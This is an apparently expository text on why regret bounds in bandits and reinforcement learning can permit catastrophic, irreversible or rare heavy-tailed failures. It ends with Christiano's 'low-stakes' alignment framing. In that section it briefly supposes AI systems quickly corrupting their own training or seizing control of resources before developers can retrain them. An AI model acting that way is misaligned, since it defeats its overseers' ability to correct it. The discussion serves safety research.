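Even an effect that lasts a single round can slow learning. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes its action, as a factory incurs a cost when it reconfigures a production line. The loss has a memory of one round because it depends on the current action and the one before. The paper compares the learner with a fixed action that never incurs the switching loss. Ordinary regret would add that loss to the fixed action's total whenever the fixed action differed from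 the learner's previous one.

Dekel and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest regret a bandit learner can guarantee in this setting grows as $T^{2/3}$. With full feedback, it still grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

The proof of the lower bound uses losses that drift up and down together, with one action always slightly better than the rest. A learner with full feedback sees the difference at once. A bandit learner that stays with one action sees only the drift, so it has to switch to compare actions, and each switch reveals very little. If the better action's advantage is about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, identifying it takes on the order of $T^{2/3}$ switches. A learner that doesn't identify it also loses on the order of $T^{2/3}$ over the run.

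Dekel and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with a $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee to switch in nearly a constant fraction of all rounds. Exp3 has such a guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. So if every switch wears the equipment a little, a good bound on ordinary regret doesn't show that the equipment will last.

### Judging the learner from where it now stands

In reinforcement learning, many guarantees give the comparator the learner's past but its own future. They ask how well the learner does from its current state compared with the best policy from the same state. For discounted MDPs, Jiafan He and colleagues, and Shuang Liu and Hao Su, used a regret of this kind in 2021:

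$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state the learner has reached, $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected discounted reward from that state, and $V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$ is the expected discounted reward from there under the learner's own behaviour. Plaut and colleagues say such measures define regret "relative to prior errors", because they allow a catastrophe as long as the learner does as well as possible afterwards.

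Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis introduced a related measure, the sample complexity of exploration. It counts the rounds in which the learner's value falls more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ below $V^*(s_t)$. An algorithm is called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with high probability, this count stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem.

The machine with the states Running, Stalled and Broken shows what these measures leave out. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the best value is 10 in Running, 9 in Stalled and 0 in Broken. The learner that breaks this machine in round 4 has shortfalls of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 9 in its first four rounds. From round 5 on, its shortfall is 0, because even the best policy earns nothing in Broken.

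A second learner plays "rush" ten times over 1,000 rounds, about 100 rounds apart, and always restarts the machine. The learner loses one unit of reward each time the machine stalls.

| Measure over 1,000 rounds | Breaks the machine in round 4 | Stalls and restarts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3 | 990 |
| Regret against the best policy from the start | 997 | 10 |
| Regret along the learner's own states | 33.4 | about 90 |
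| Rounds with a shortfall above 0.5 | 4 | 60 |

On the last two measures, the learner that breaks the machine looks better because it makes its fatal mistake early and then has no further chance to fall short.

These measures do reflect the approach to a trap, because the future loss lowers the learner's value before the loss occurs. But each round's shortfall is at most 10 in this example, while the real loss continues for as long as the machine would have run. A bound on this kind of regret can therefore hold in a multichain MDP without any assumption about recovery. The bound limits how long the learner behaves badly given its current state, which may be Broken.

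### Agents that are optimal in the limit

Asymptotic optimality applies this idea to environments that need not be MDPs. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two forms. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the difference between the best value still attainable and the agent's value goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that difference over time goes to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes, but less and less often.

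Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can satisfy both definitions by deliberately entering a "hell" it can't leave, because every policy is equally good there. They say this seems unavoidable when an agent has to learn where mistakes can be permanent, and that PAC algorithms for general finite MDPs have the same problem.

Even this forgiving standard requires a lot of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, provided that the discounting is computable. In one environment in their proof, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so an agent that is optimal in the limit must eventually stop playing long stretches of "down". A second environment looks the same up to that point, but in it a long enough stretch of "down" leads to a reward of 1 in every later round that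 the agent plays "down". The agent never finds this out and gets at most half the reward it could.

Their proof covers only agents that never choose at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomising agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The more Inq expects to learn from a stretch of exploration, the more likely it is to explore.

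*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's terminology, incapacitated.

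An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation where following some fixed plan for a fixed number of rounds would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. The agent can still receive maximal rewards occasionally, but not near-maximal rewards forever.

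The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the agent follows some plan only finitely often, although it keeps returning to the situation where it could. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that following the plan one more time leads to maximal rewards forever. The agent has seen nothing to distinguish the two, and must be optimal in the limit in both. Since it earns less than the maximum, it isn't optimal in the second one. So it must follow every such plan infinitely often.
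2. One of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is below 1% after 500 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being regularly accessible, meaning that the dangerous situation no longer occurs in a positive fraction of all rounds. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq and Thompson sampling, end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven Assumption.

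Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality leads to disaster. This result is stronger than the observation that no-regret algorithms fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality is a lower standard than sublinear regret. Sublinear regret requires the learner to do as well as was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation.

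The argument depends on the agent not being able to rule out any computable environment. If a designer could exclude environments in which a fatal plan leads to paradise, the agent would have no reason to try that plan. The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction might come after a thousand rounds or after more rounds than any real system will run.

The word "incapacitated" is more open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability, since even a pen gives a person that power. They accept that this doesn't apply to a chess program. But destruction would also become inaccessible if the agent, or someone else, permanently removed the hazard, which would be a good outcome. The theorem doesn't distinguish this case from a loss of ability.

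A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this fate by giving up on asymptotic optimality. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the rewards never starting. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the outset is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking action 0. If the agent tries action 1 in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that the rewards will never start rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. If action 1 starts giving rewards in round 1,000, the agent will get only half the available reward in every round from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

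### Splitting regret into actions and states

Plaut and colleagues, in their paper on irreversible dynamics, split MDP regret in a way that makes these omissions easy to locate. Let $G_{\text{mentor}}$ be the expected total reward of a mentor that follows its own policy from the start, and $G_{\text{learner}}$ the learner's expected total reward. A mixed total, $G_{\text{mixed}}$, adds up the immediate rewards that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the learner visits. Plaut and colleagues subtract the mixed total from the mentor's and then add it back:

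$$G_{\text{mentor}} - G_{\text{learner}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{mentor}} - G_{\text{mixed}})}_{\text{state-based regret}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{mixed}} - G_{\text{learner}})}_{\text{action-based regret}}$$

Action-based regret measures how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the states the learner visits. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have visited. This split is used to prove a guarantee for a learner that can ask the mentor for help.

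For the five-round broken machine, with "always A" as the mentor, the action-based part is 5 − 4 = 1 and the state-based part is 4 − 2 = 2. The ordinary regret of 1 is the action-based part.

The learner that forces the stalled machine is a more extreme case. Over 1,000 rounds, the best policy earns 1,000. In the states the learner visited, the best policy's actions would earn 3, one for each round in Running. The learner also earned 3, so its action-based regret is 0 and its state-based regret is 997. A measure that compares only immediate rewards in the states the learner visited therefore cannot detect the mistake.

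| Measure | Comparator's situation in round $t$ | What the measure omits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | The learner's, for that round only | All state-based regret |
| Regret along the learner's own states, PAC-MDP, asymptotic optimality | The learner's, then its own from there on | State-based regret that earlier choices have already made unavoidable |
| Policy regret, MDP regret from a common start | Its own since round 1 | Neither part |

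The comparator's term in the formula usually shows which row applies. If that term contains the learner's state $s_t$ or past actions, the comparator is evaluated with the consequences of the learner's mistakes already in place.

The one exception is when a single round's reward includes the lasting consequences of the action. In another model that Plaut and colleagues use, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. "Force" would then score 0 in Stalled and "restart" would score 1, so the action-based part is enough to identify the mistake. But the learner can't observe this payoff, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was. It gets its feedback from the mentor instead.

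## Checking the size, number and spread of losses

Even a regret bound that evaluates the comparator on the history its own actions would have produced can permit a disaster. The bound may require every loss to be small, allow more disasters as the horizon grows, or limit only an average over runs, which a few terrible runs hardly change. Some arithmetic usually shows which applies.

### The range of the losses

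The bounds for Hedge, Exp3 and UCB1 assume losses or rewards between 0 and 1. If losses can range from 0 to $B$, one can divide them all by $B$, run the algorithm, and multiply the resulting bound by $B$. For Hedge with $N$ actions, the average regret per round is then at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With two actions and losses between 0 and $B$, the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after about $0.35B^2$ rounds. If an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000, that takes about 350 billion rounds. Exp3's bound takes about 9.5 trillion. A better algorithm can't remove the factor $B$, because rescaling the losses from $[0,1]$ to $[0,B]$ multiplies the lower bounds by $B$ too.

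The wide range also makes the learner respond very little to ordinary losses. With $B = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a million rounds, Hedge's best learning rate is about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$. If one action has a loss of 1 in every round and the other has none, Hedge still plays the worse action with probability 49.9% at the end.

Scaling losses so that the worst outcome has a loss of 1 can hide the problem. If that outcome is a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, the mistake has a loss of one millionth. An average regret of 0.01 per round is then as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes in every round, or one catastrophe every 100 rounds.

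### A bandit model with catastrophes

A model based on an idea by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor removes this factor from the bound. In round $t$, arm $i$ has a reward $R_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 and a probability $C_t(i)$ of causing a catastrophe. Its net payoff is

$$M_t(i) = R_t(i) - \frac{C_t(i)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. With $\tau = 10^{-20}$, a catastrophe outweighs the maximum reward from $10^{20}$ rounds. If the learner simply ran Exp3 on these payoffs, the bound on average regret would fall below 1 only after about $10^{41}$ rounds, even with two arms.

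The learner has two kinds of round. In an exploration round, it observes the chosen arm's reward and risk but receives no payoff. In a deployment round, it receives the payoff but observes nothing. The adversary sets the rewards and risks after seeing the probability that the learner will pick each arm. The comparator deploys the best arm in every round, so exploring adds to the learner's regret.

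The method has four parts.

1. The learner limits the penalty for risk to a cap $z$, which gives the surrogate payoff $S_t(i) = R_t(i) - \min(C_t(i)/\tau,\, z)$.
2. After picking an arm, it explores with a probability of at least $\min(C_t(i)/(z\tau),\, 1)$, and never less than a base rate $\gamma$. It therefore always explores when the risk is $z\tau$ or more.
3. It divides the surrogate payoff it observes by the probability of exploring, which makes its estimates right on average, as in Exp3.
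4. It uses Exp3 on these estimates to choose arms.

The cap understates the penalty only for arms with a risk above $z\tau$, which the learner never deploys, so the surrogate payoff equals the real payoff for every arm it does deploy. The comparator's surrogate payoff is at least as high as its real payoff, so a bound on surrogate regret is also a bound on real regret. Exploring a dangerous arm still produces a low surrogate payoff, so Exp3 learns to pick such arms less often and the need to explore declines.

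With $z = T^{1/6}$ and $\gamma = T^{-1/6}$, the regret and the number of exploration rounds both grow no faster than $T^{5/6}$ with high probability, and neither bound depends on $\tau$. The constants are still large. For two arms and a 99% guarantee, the bound at a million rounds is worse than the regret of a learner that explores in every round. The guaranteed average regret falls to 0.1 after about 1.7 trillion rounds, compared with about $10^{43}$ for Exp3 on the real payoffs. The analysis is deliberately loose, and a rate near $T^{2/3}$ may be possible.

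The model assumes that one arm is safe in every round. This is reasonable for a system that can safely do nothing, but not for a car in moving traffic. The model also assumes that the learner has advance estimates of how often it should explore each arm. These estimates must never be too low, and their total over the run must be at most a constant multiple of the ideal total.

The factor of $10^{20}$ reappears in the second assumption. Over 1.7 trillion rounds, $z$ is about 110, so the estimates must flag any risk above about $10^{-18}$ per round without raising constant false alarms about safe arms. No feasible number of trials could measure such a risk, so the estimates and the observations in exploration rounds would have to come from something like simulations or human judgement.

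Most of the protection against catastrophes also comes from the estimates. Because the learner never deploys an arm with a risk above $z\tau$, its total risk over the 1.7 trillion rounds is at most about two in a million, however badly Exp3 chooses. Exp3 mainly reduces the time spent exploring.

### Average risk and total risk

A regret bound with losses between 0 and 1 can still allow too many disasters. Suppose that the loss in each round is the probability of a catastrophe, and that one action is always safe. The learner's regret is then the sum of these probabilities. If it runs a risk of 0.001 in each of 1,000,000 rounds, its average regret is only 0.001, but its chance of surviving all the rounds is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{-1000}$.

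The table shows what Hedge's bound for two actions permits if the total risk is as high as the bound allows.

| Rounds | Total risk | Average risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.059 | at most 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.0059 | below $10^{-25}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 589 | 0.00059 | below $10^{-255}$ |

As the horizon grows, average regret falls, but so does the chance of survival. A 99% chance of surviving a million rounds requires a total risk of about 0.01, or an average of $10^{-8}$ per round. This is why Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero when a single failure is final.

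In the catastrophe model, each payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of surviving round $t$, given survival so far. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the chance of surviving the whole run, even if the risks in different rounds are related. Adding them can be misleading. Payoffs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 4, as do five payoffs of 0.8, but a learner with the first set is certain to fail, while a learner with the second survives with probability of about 0.33.

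When the risks add up to a small total, checking the sum is enough, because the chance of a catastrophe is never more than that sum. So if a learner's total risk goes to zero, its probability of survival goes to one.

Regret measured as a difference between two products can also be small when the learner causes a catastrophe. A mentor with a 1% risk per round has only about a 0.00004 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so no learner's regret against that mentor can exceed about 0.00004, even if the learner causes a catastrophe immediately. A reader should therefore check that the mentor is likely to survive.

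Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the loss in each round is $-\ln \mu_t$, then a regret of $R$ means that the learner's chance of survival is $e^{-R}$ times the comparator's. A round in which catastrophe is certain has infinite loss, so no number of good rounds can offset it. Logarithmic loss therefore combines the risks correctly, but the regret may still grow. With a regret of $\ln T$, usually an excellent result, the learner's chance of survival is $1/T$ times the comparator's, or one millionth of it over a million rounds.

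Plaut and colleagues note that existing bounds for this objective are sublinear, not subconstant, and assume that the learner sees its payoff in every round. Even constant regret could leave a high chance of disaster. A learner that picks one of ten policies at random and never changes it has at least a tenth of the best policy's chance of survival, so its logarithmic regret is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, over any horizon. But it learns nothing and may have a 90% chance of disaster. Logarithmic losses also have no upper limit unless every action has some minimum chance of survival, so their range is again a problem.

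Bounds on the geometric mean of payoffs, such as those Barman and colleagues proved for bandits in 2023, control only the average risk. If each payoff is the probability of surviving a round, a geometric mean of 0.999 over a million rounds gives a chance of about $e^{-1000}$ of surviving them all.

### Rare runs with very large regret

An algorithm can have low expected regret and still have rare runs that go very badly. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that the algorithms with the lowest expected regret necessarily have such runs.

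They call an algorithm optimized if its expected number of plays of each worse arm matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound in the limit. Examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that calculates its confidence limits from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For many continuous reward distributions, including normal distributions with a known variance, the regret of an optimized algorithm satisfies

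$$\Pr(R_T > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ from any fixed positive power of $T$ up to a constant fraction of $T$. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so constant factors may be off. Over a million rounds, the chance of a regret above 100,000 is very roughly one in 100,000. The tail has the shape of a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a distribution with frequent extreme values, except that the horizon cuts it off.

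These runs typically happen because the best arm pays unusually little early on. In the earlier example, where the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, suppose the better arm pays 0 in each of its first 20 plays. KL-UCB's upper limit for that arm then drops below 0.5 and stays there for the rest of a million rounds. The learner plays the worse arm almost every time, so it gets too little new data on the better arm to correct its estimate, and it loses about 400,000.

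Twenty zeros in a row have a probability of only $10^{-20}$, so the tail here is much lighter than $1/x$. For KL-UCB with these two arms, Fan and Glynn give a decay of about $x^{-3.3}$. But if the arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.89, seven zeros are enough, and their probability is $10^{-7}$. Fan and Glynn show that every optimized algorithm's tail comes arbitrarily close to $1/x$ when the two best arms are similar enough.

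Overrating a bad arm is less dangerous than underrating a good one, because the learner keeps playing the bad arm and soon collects evidence against it. To lose an amount proportional to $T$ by overrating, the learner would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to $T$, while underrating takes a number of unlucky rewards proportional only to $\ln T$.

The reward model also affects the tail. Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader families of rewards in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They show that the condition behind the $1/x$ tail fails for the family of all distributions on a bounded range, so the worst kind of tail isn't inevitable there. When the rewards can take only finitely many values, their upper bound on the tail matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

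Wrong assumptions about the rewards can make the tail even heavier. Suppose an algorithm is optimized for normally distributed rewards, but their true standard deviation is twice what the designer assumed. The chance of regret proportional to $T$ then falls only as about $T^{-1/4}$. At a million rounds, that chance is about 3% instead of one in a million. Expected regret grows at least roughly as $T^{3/4}$, when it would have been logarithmic had the assumption been correct.

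### The cost of lighter tails

More exploration makes these failures rarer. Fan and Glynn show that increasing a UCB algorithm's exploration by a factor of $1+b$ reduces the probability of regret above $x$ from about $1/x$ to about $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration would lower the chance of regret above 100,000 from roughly one in 100,000 to roughly one in ten billion.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, 2022) aim for a regret tail that falls exponentially in some power of $T$. They prove that no algorithm can have such a tail if its expected regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of $T$, which rules out all algorithms with logarithmic regret. But such a tail is compatible with a worst-case expected regret of about $\sqrt{T}$.

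Their design changes only the confidence bonus. After $n$ plays of an arm, the standard and new bonuses are

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln T}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{\eta\,T\ln T}}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\eta$ is a tuning constant. The new bonus is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{T/n}$. It is very wide at first, which makes it hard to dismiss an unlucky arm, but it shrinks faster as the plays accumulate. With two arms, the chance of regret proportional to $T$ falls as $e^{-c\sqrt{T}}$ for some constant $c$, and no algorithm with worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ can improve on that order.

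The new bonus increases typical regret, as the arms with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 show. Successive elimination, one of the algorithms the paper modifies, plays the arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Over a million rounds with $\eta = 4$, the algorithm with the standard bonus typically eliminates the worse arm after about 345 plays, for a regret of about 140. With the new bonus, it takes about 18,600 plays, for a regret of about 7,400, but the theorem's bound on the chance of a regret above 100,000 is less than $10^{-33}$.

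Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, derive the general trade-off. If an algorithm allows expected regret of order $T^\beta$ on each fixed problem, the lowest achievable chance of a much larger regret is about $e^{-T^\beta}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Achieving this rate requires knowing the horizon $T$ in advance. Otherwise the chance of a regret above $x$ is about $e^{-x^\beta}$. With $\beta = 1/4$, a million rounds and $x = 1{,}000$, the exponent is about −32 if the horizon is known and about −6 if it isn't.

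Lighter tails make the learner less likely to abandon a good arm, but they don't make the bad arm safer to try. If, as before, each play of the worse arm has a 1% chance of destroying the system, a learner has a 3% chance of surviving 345 plays and almost no chance of surviving 18,600. The extra exploration protects against unlucky data in a problem with a single state, but it is the wrong response if playing the arm can destroy the system.

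### Learners that can go bankrupt

In a survival bandit problem, the learner starts with a budget and must stop if it runs out. Perotto and colleagues posed this as an open problem at a 2019 conference, asking for a definition, the best achievable performance and policies that achieve it. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) tests a heuristic for the simplest version, in which each round raises or lowers the budget by 1. It likens the learner to a stock trader who must avoid bankruptcy.

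Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, allow rewards anywhere between −1 and 1 and study budgets that are small compared with the horizon. They prove that no policy has sublinear regret in this setting. For every policy, there are some arms on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to $T$. The reason is visible in an approximation that they give for sensible policies:

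$$\text{expected reward} \;\approx\; \Pr(\text{no ruin}) \times \text{expected reward without a budget limit}$$

The second factor is proportional to $T$, so even a small increase in the chance of ruin leads to a loss proportional to $T$.

Suppose the budget is 5, and the better arm gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. A learner that always plays it is eventually ruined with probability $(0.4/0.6)^5$, or 13%. If the learner first plays three rounds on another arm, which wins with probability only 0.4, the chance of ruin rises to 21%. In an ordinary bandit calculation, the expected loss from those three plays is 1.2 units. Over a million rounds, the actual expected loss is about 15,500 units, because the better arm would have earned about 200,000 in each of the extra runs that end in ruin.

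The arm that earns the most may not be the best one to start with. Suppose one arm gives +1 with probability 0.1, −1 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. It earns 0.09 per round on average, less than the 0.2 from the arm that wins with probability 0.6. But with a budget of 3, its chance of ruin is 0.1%, compared with 30% for the other arm. A learner who knew this would play the safer arm until the budget reached about 50, then switch. This takes around 520 rounds and gives up only about 57 units of expected reward. Riou and colleagues describe the task as exploitation, then exploration, then exploitation again, because a learner has to build up its budget safely before it can experiment without a high risk of ruin.

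No policy is best for every set of arms, so "The Survival Bandit Problem" aims for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every set of arms and better on some. The paper proves that its policy EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE is Pareto-optimal when rewards are −1, 0 or 1. This doesn't guarantee that ruin is unlikely. With a budget of 3, if every arm loses with probability 0.4 or more, any learner has at least a 6.4% chance of ruin in the first three rounds.

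Bankruptcy is also a mild kind of trap. The learner can lose at most 1 per round and can watch its budget shrink, so it has some warning and can make a few mistakes, whereas an action that leads straight to Hell gives it no warning and no room for mistakes.

### When most runs fall short of the average

Baumann and colleagues raise a problem with the expected value itself. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many separate runs equals the average over time within one long run. Most users have only one run, and if the two averages differ, a policy with the highest expected reward can do badly in almost every run.

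In one example, an agent starts with 100 units and chooses what fraction of its wealth to bet on a fair coin each round. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%, so the expected gain is 5% of the stake. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which after 100 rounds is about 13,150 units. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a run with 50 of each ends with about half a unit. Expected wealth is high because a few runs with many heads end with enormous wealth.

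When regret is measured by expected wealth, staking everything has zero regret. An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time has an expected final wealth of only about 346, so its regret is about 12,800. Yet in a run with equal numbers of heads and tails, it ends with about 186, some 360 times as much as the agent that stakes everything.

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem in practice. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents trained on this game with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, ended with less than they started with. Maximising average reward over an infinite horizon doesn't solve the problem, because that criterion still takes an expectation over runs.

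For the coin game, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth works and leads to the stake of one quarter. When the right transformation is unknown, an agent can try to learn it from a run's returns. There are two other methods: one estimates the growth rate within a single run, and the other makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly during training. All three improved results in the coin game, but researchers have so far applied them only to fairly simple environments.

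Absorbing states, such as the destruction of the delivery robot, also make rewards non-ergodic. Better choices can't restore a destroyed robot as they can a shrunken fortune, so transforming the robot's rewards can change how much risk the agent accepts but can't identify which untried action is fatal.

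## When mistakes are small enough for a regret bound to suffice

A regret bound can be enough assurance if no single mistake matters much. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined such situations as "low-stakes". In these situations, a few decisions can't make much difference, so what matters is the system's average behavior over a period far longer than one cycle of gathering data and retraining.

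The definition places conditions on the world as well as on the system. For example, AI systems must not be able to quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If one tries, its developers must have time to retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

### The quantities ρ and k

Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Christiano uses $U_t(y)$, the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and an aligned model, about as capable as the real one, makes every later decision.

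- $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change expected utility, given good decisions afterwards. It is an upper limit on $U_t(y)-U_t(y')$ for any two outputs.
- $k$ is the delay before retraining. The system can learn from everything up to decision $t$ in time for decision $t+k$.

The target is total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve, where $\rho k$ is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Christiano doesn't specify the constant factor in this bound.

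### How the total shortfall becomes a sum of single steps

The machine with the states Running, Stalled and Broken illustrates the argument. In a 1,000-round run, a learner plays "steady" twice, then "rush", then "force". After each decision, we can consider how much the whole run would earn if every later decision were good.

| Latest decision | Total reward if all later decisions are good | Loss from this decision |
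|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1,000 | |
| steady | 1,000 | 0 |
| steady | 1,000 | 0 |
| rush | 999 | 1 |
| force | 3 | 996 |
| any of the remaining 996 | 3 | 0 |

The losses add up to the learner's regret of 997.

In general, let $y_t$ be the learner's output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's output in the same situation. The value $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes a good decision at $t+1$, so making that decision leaves expected utility unchanged, and $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

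$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

The performance difference lemma is a standard result of the same form in reinforcement learning. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) credits it to Kakade and Langford.

The calculation counts all 996 lost rewards against "force" in the round when the learner chose it, whereas the action-based regret of the same run was 0. It includes the lasting damage even though the comparator's output $y_t^*$ depends on the situation the learner has created, which is usually a sign that such damage has been left out.

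### Where convexity enters

The sum on the right is ordinary regret, with $-U_t$ as the loss. A learner that keeps this regret low therefore keeps the total shortfall low. Christiano proposes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a little in the direction that reduces an estimate of the loss.

The proof for gradient descent needs the loss to be convex in the parameters $\theta$, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The slope at the current parameters then limits how much better any other setting $\theta^*$ could be:

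$$f(\theta) - f(\theta^*) \le \nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$$

If the slope is zero, no better setting exists. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives $\sqrt{T}$ as the best possible rate for general convex losses when the parameters and slopes are bounded. If a model's only parameter is the probability of choosing one output over another, its expected loss is convex because it is a straight line in that probability. The slope of the line is at most $\rho$, which is why $\rho$ appears in the bound.

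Because a neural network's loss isn't convex, gradient descent can settle where the slope is zero although much better parameters exist elsewhere, and a learner stuck there may lose a constant amount per decision. Christiano accepts that he can't prove the bound in this case and gives a heuristic argument instead. He argues that if gradient descent misses the best parameters, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the aligned model should be compared with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this and said he would revise his view if later ones were not.

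*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) proves a regret bound for gradient descent on deep networks in a restricted case. It measures regret only against networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and the permitted distance shrinks as the network gets wider. The result gives some support to Christiano's expectation, but it hardly describes how large models learn.

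He points out two more gaps in his argument. Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear, so at best we can match the aligned model as judged by our best estimates. The aligned model also changes as the real one improves, whereas the usual theorems compare the learner with something fixed. He expects similar methods to work for a changing comparator.

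### What a trap does to ρ

$\rho$ includes irreversible harm. The machine can stall in round 1 and break in round 2, which loses the remaining 998 rewards, so $\rho = 998$. With $k=1$ and no constant, the bound is about 31,600. This is true but uninformative, because the whole run can earn only 1,000 and no learner can lose more than that. A longer run doesn't help, because $\rho$ grows with the horizon. Adding a "repair" action that leads from Broken to Running reduces $\rho$ to 1 and the bound to 32.

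The diameter $D$ of an MDP limits $\rho$ in the same way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one decision can lose at most 1 in its own round and about $D$ more while the learner gets back to a better state, so $\rho$ is at most $D+1$. But $\rho$ can be much smaller than this. For example, states that the learner can never enter make $D$ infinite but don't change $\rho$.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, arrived at the same quantity. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) calls a limit on it "$\mu$-recoverability". *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small MDPs in which the learner errs at a rate $\varepsilon$. With $T = 1{,}000$ decisions and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, some algorithms keep the loss to the order of $T\varepsilon = 1$ if the learner can recover in one step. A learner trained only on the expert's own runs can still lose on the order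 of $T^2\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ in that case, the maximum possible. DAgger, an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects the expert's advice on situations the learner itself gets into, and its loss is of order 10 if recovery takes ten steps. If recovery is impossible, every algorithm can lose on the order of 1,000.

### Two cases with 100 million decisions

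Suppose a system makes $T = 100{,}000{,}000$ decisions, the delay $k$ is 1,000 decisions, and each ordinary decision is worth at most 1. The total at stake is then at most 100 million.

| $\rho$ | $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | Compared with the total at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | a tenth |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000,000 | 100,000 times as large |

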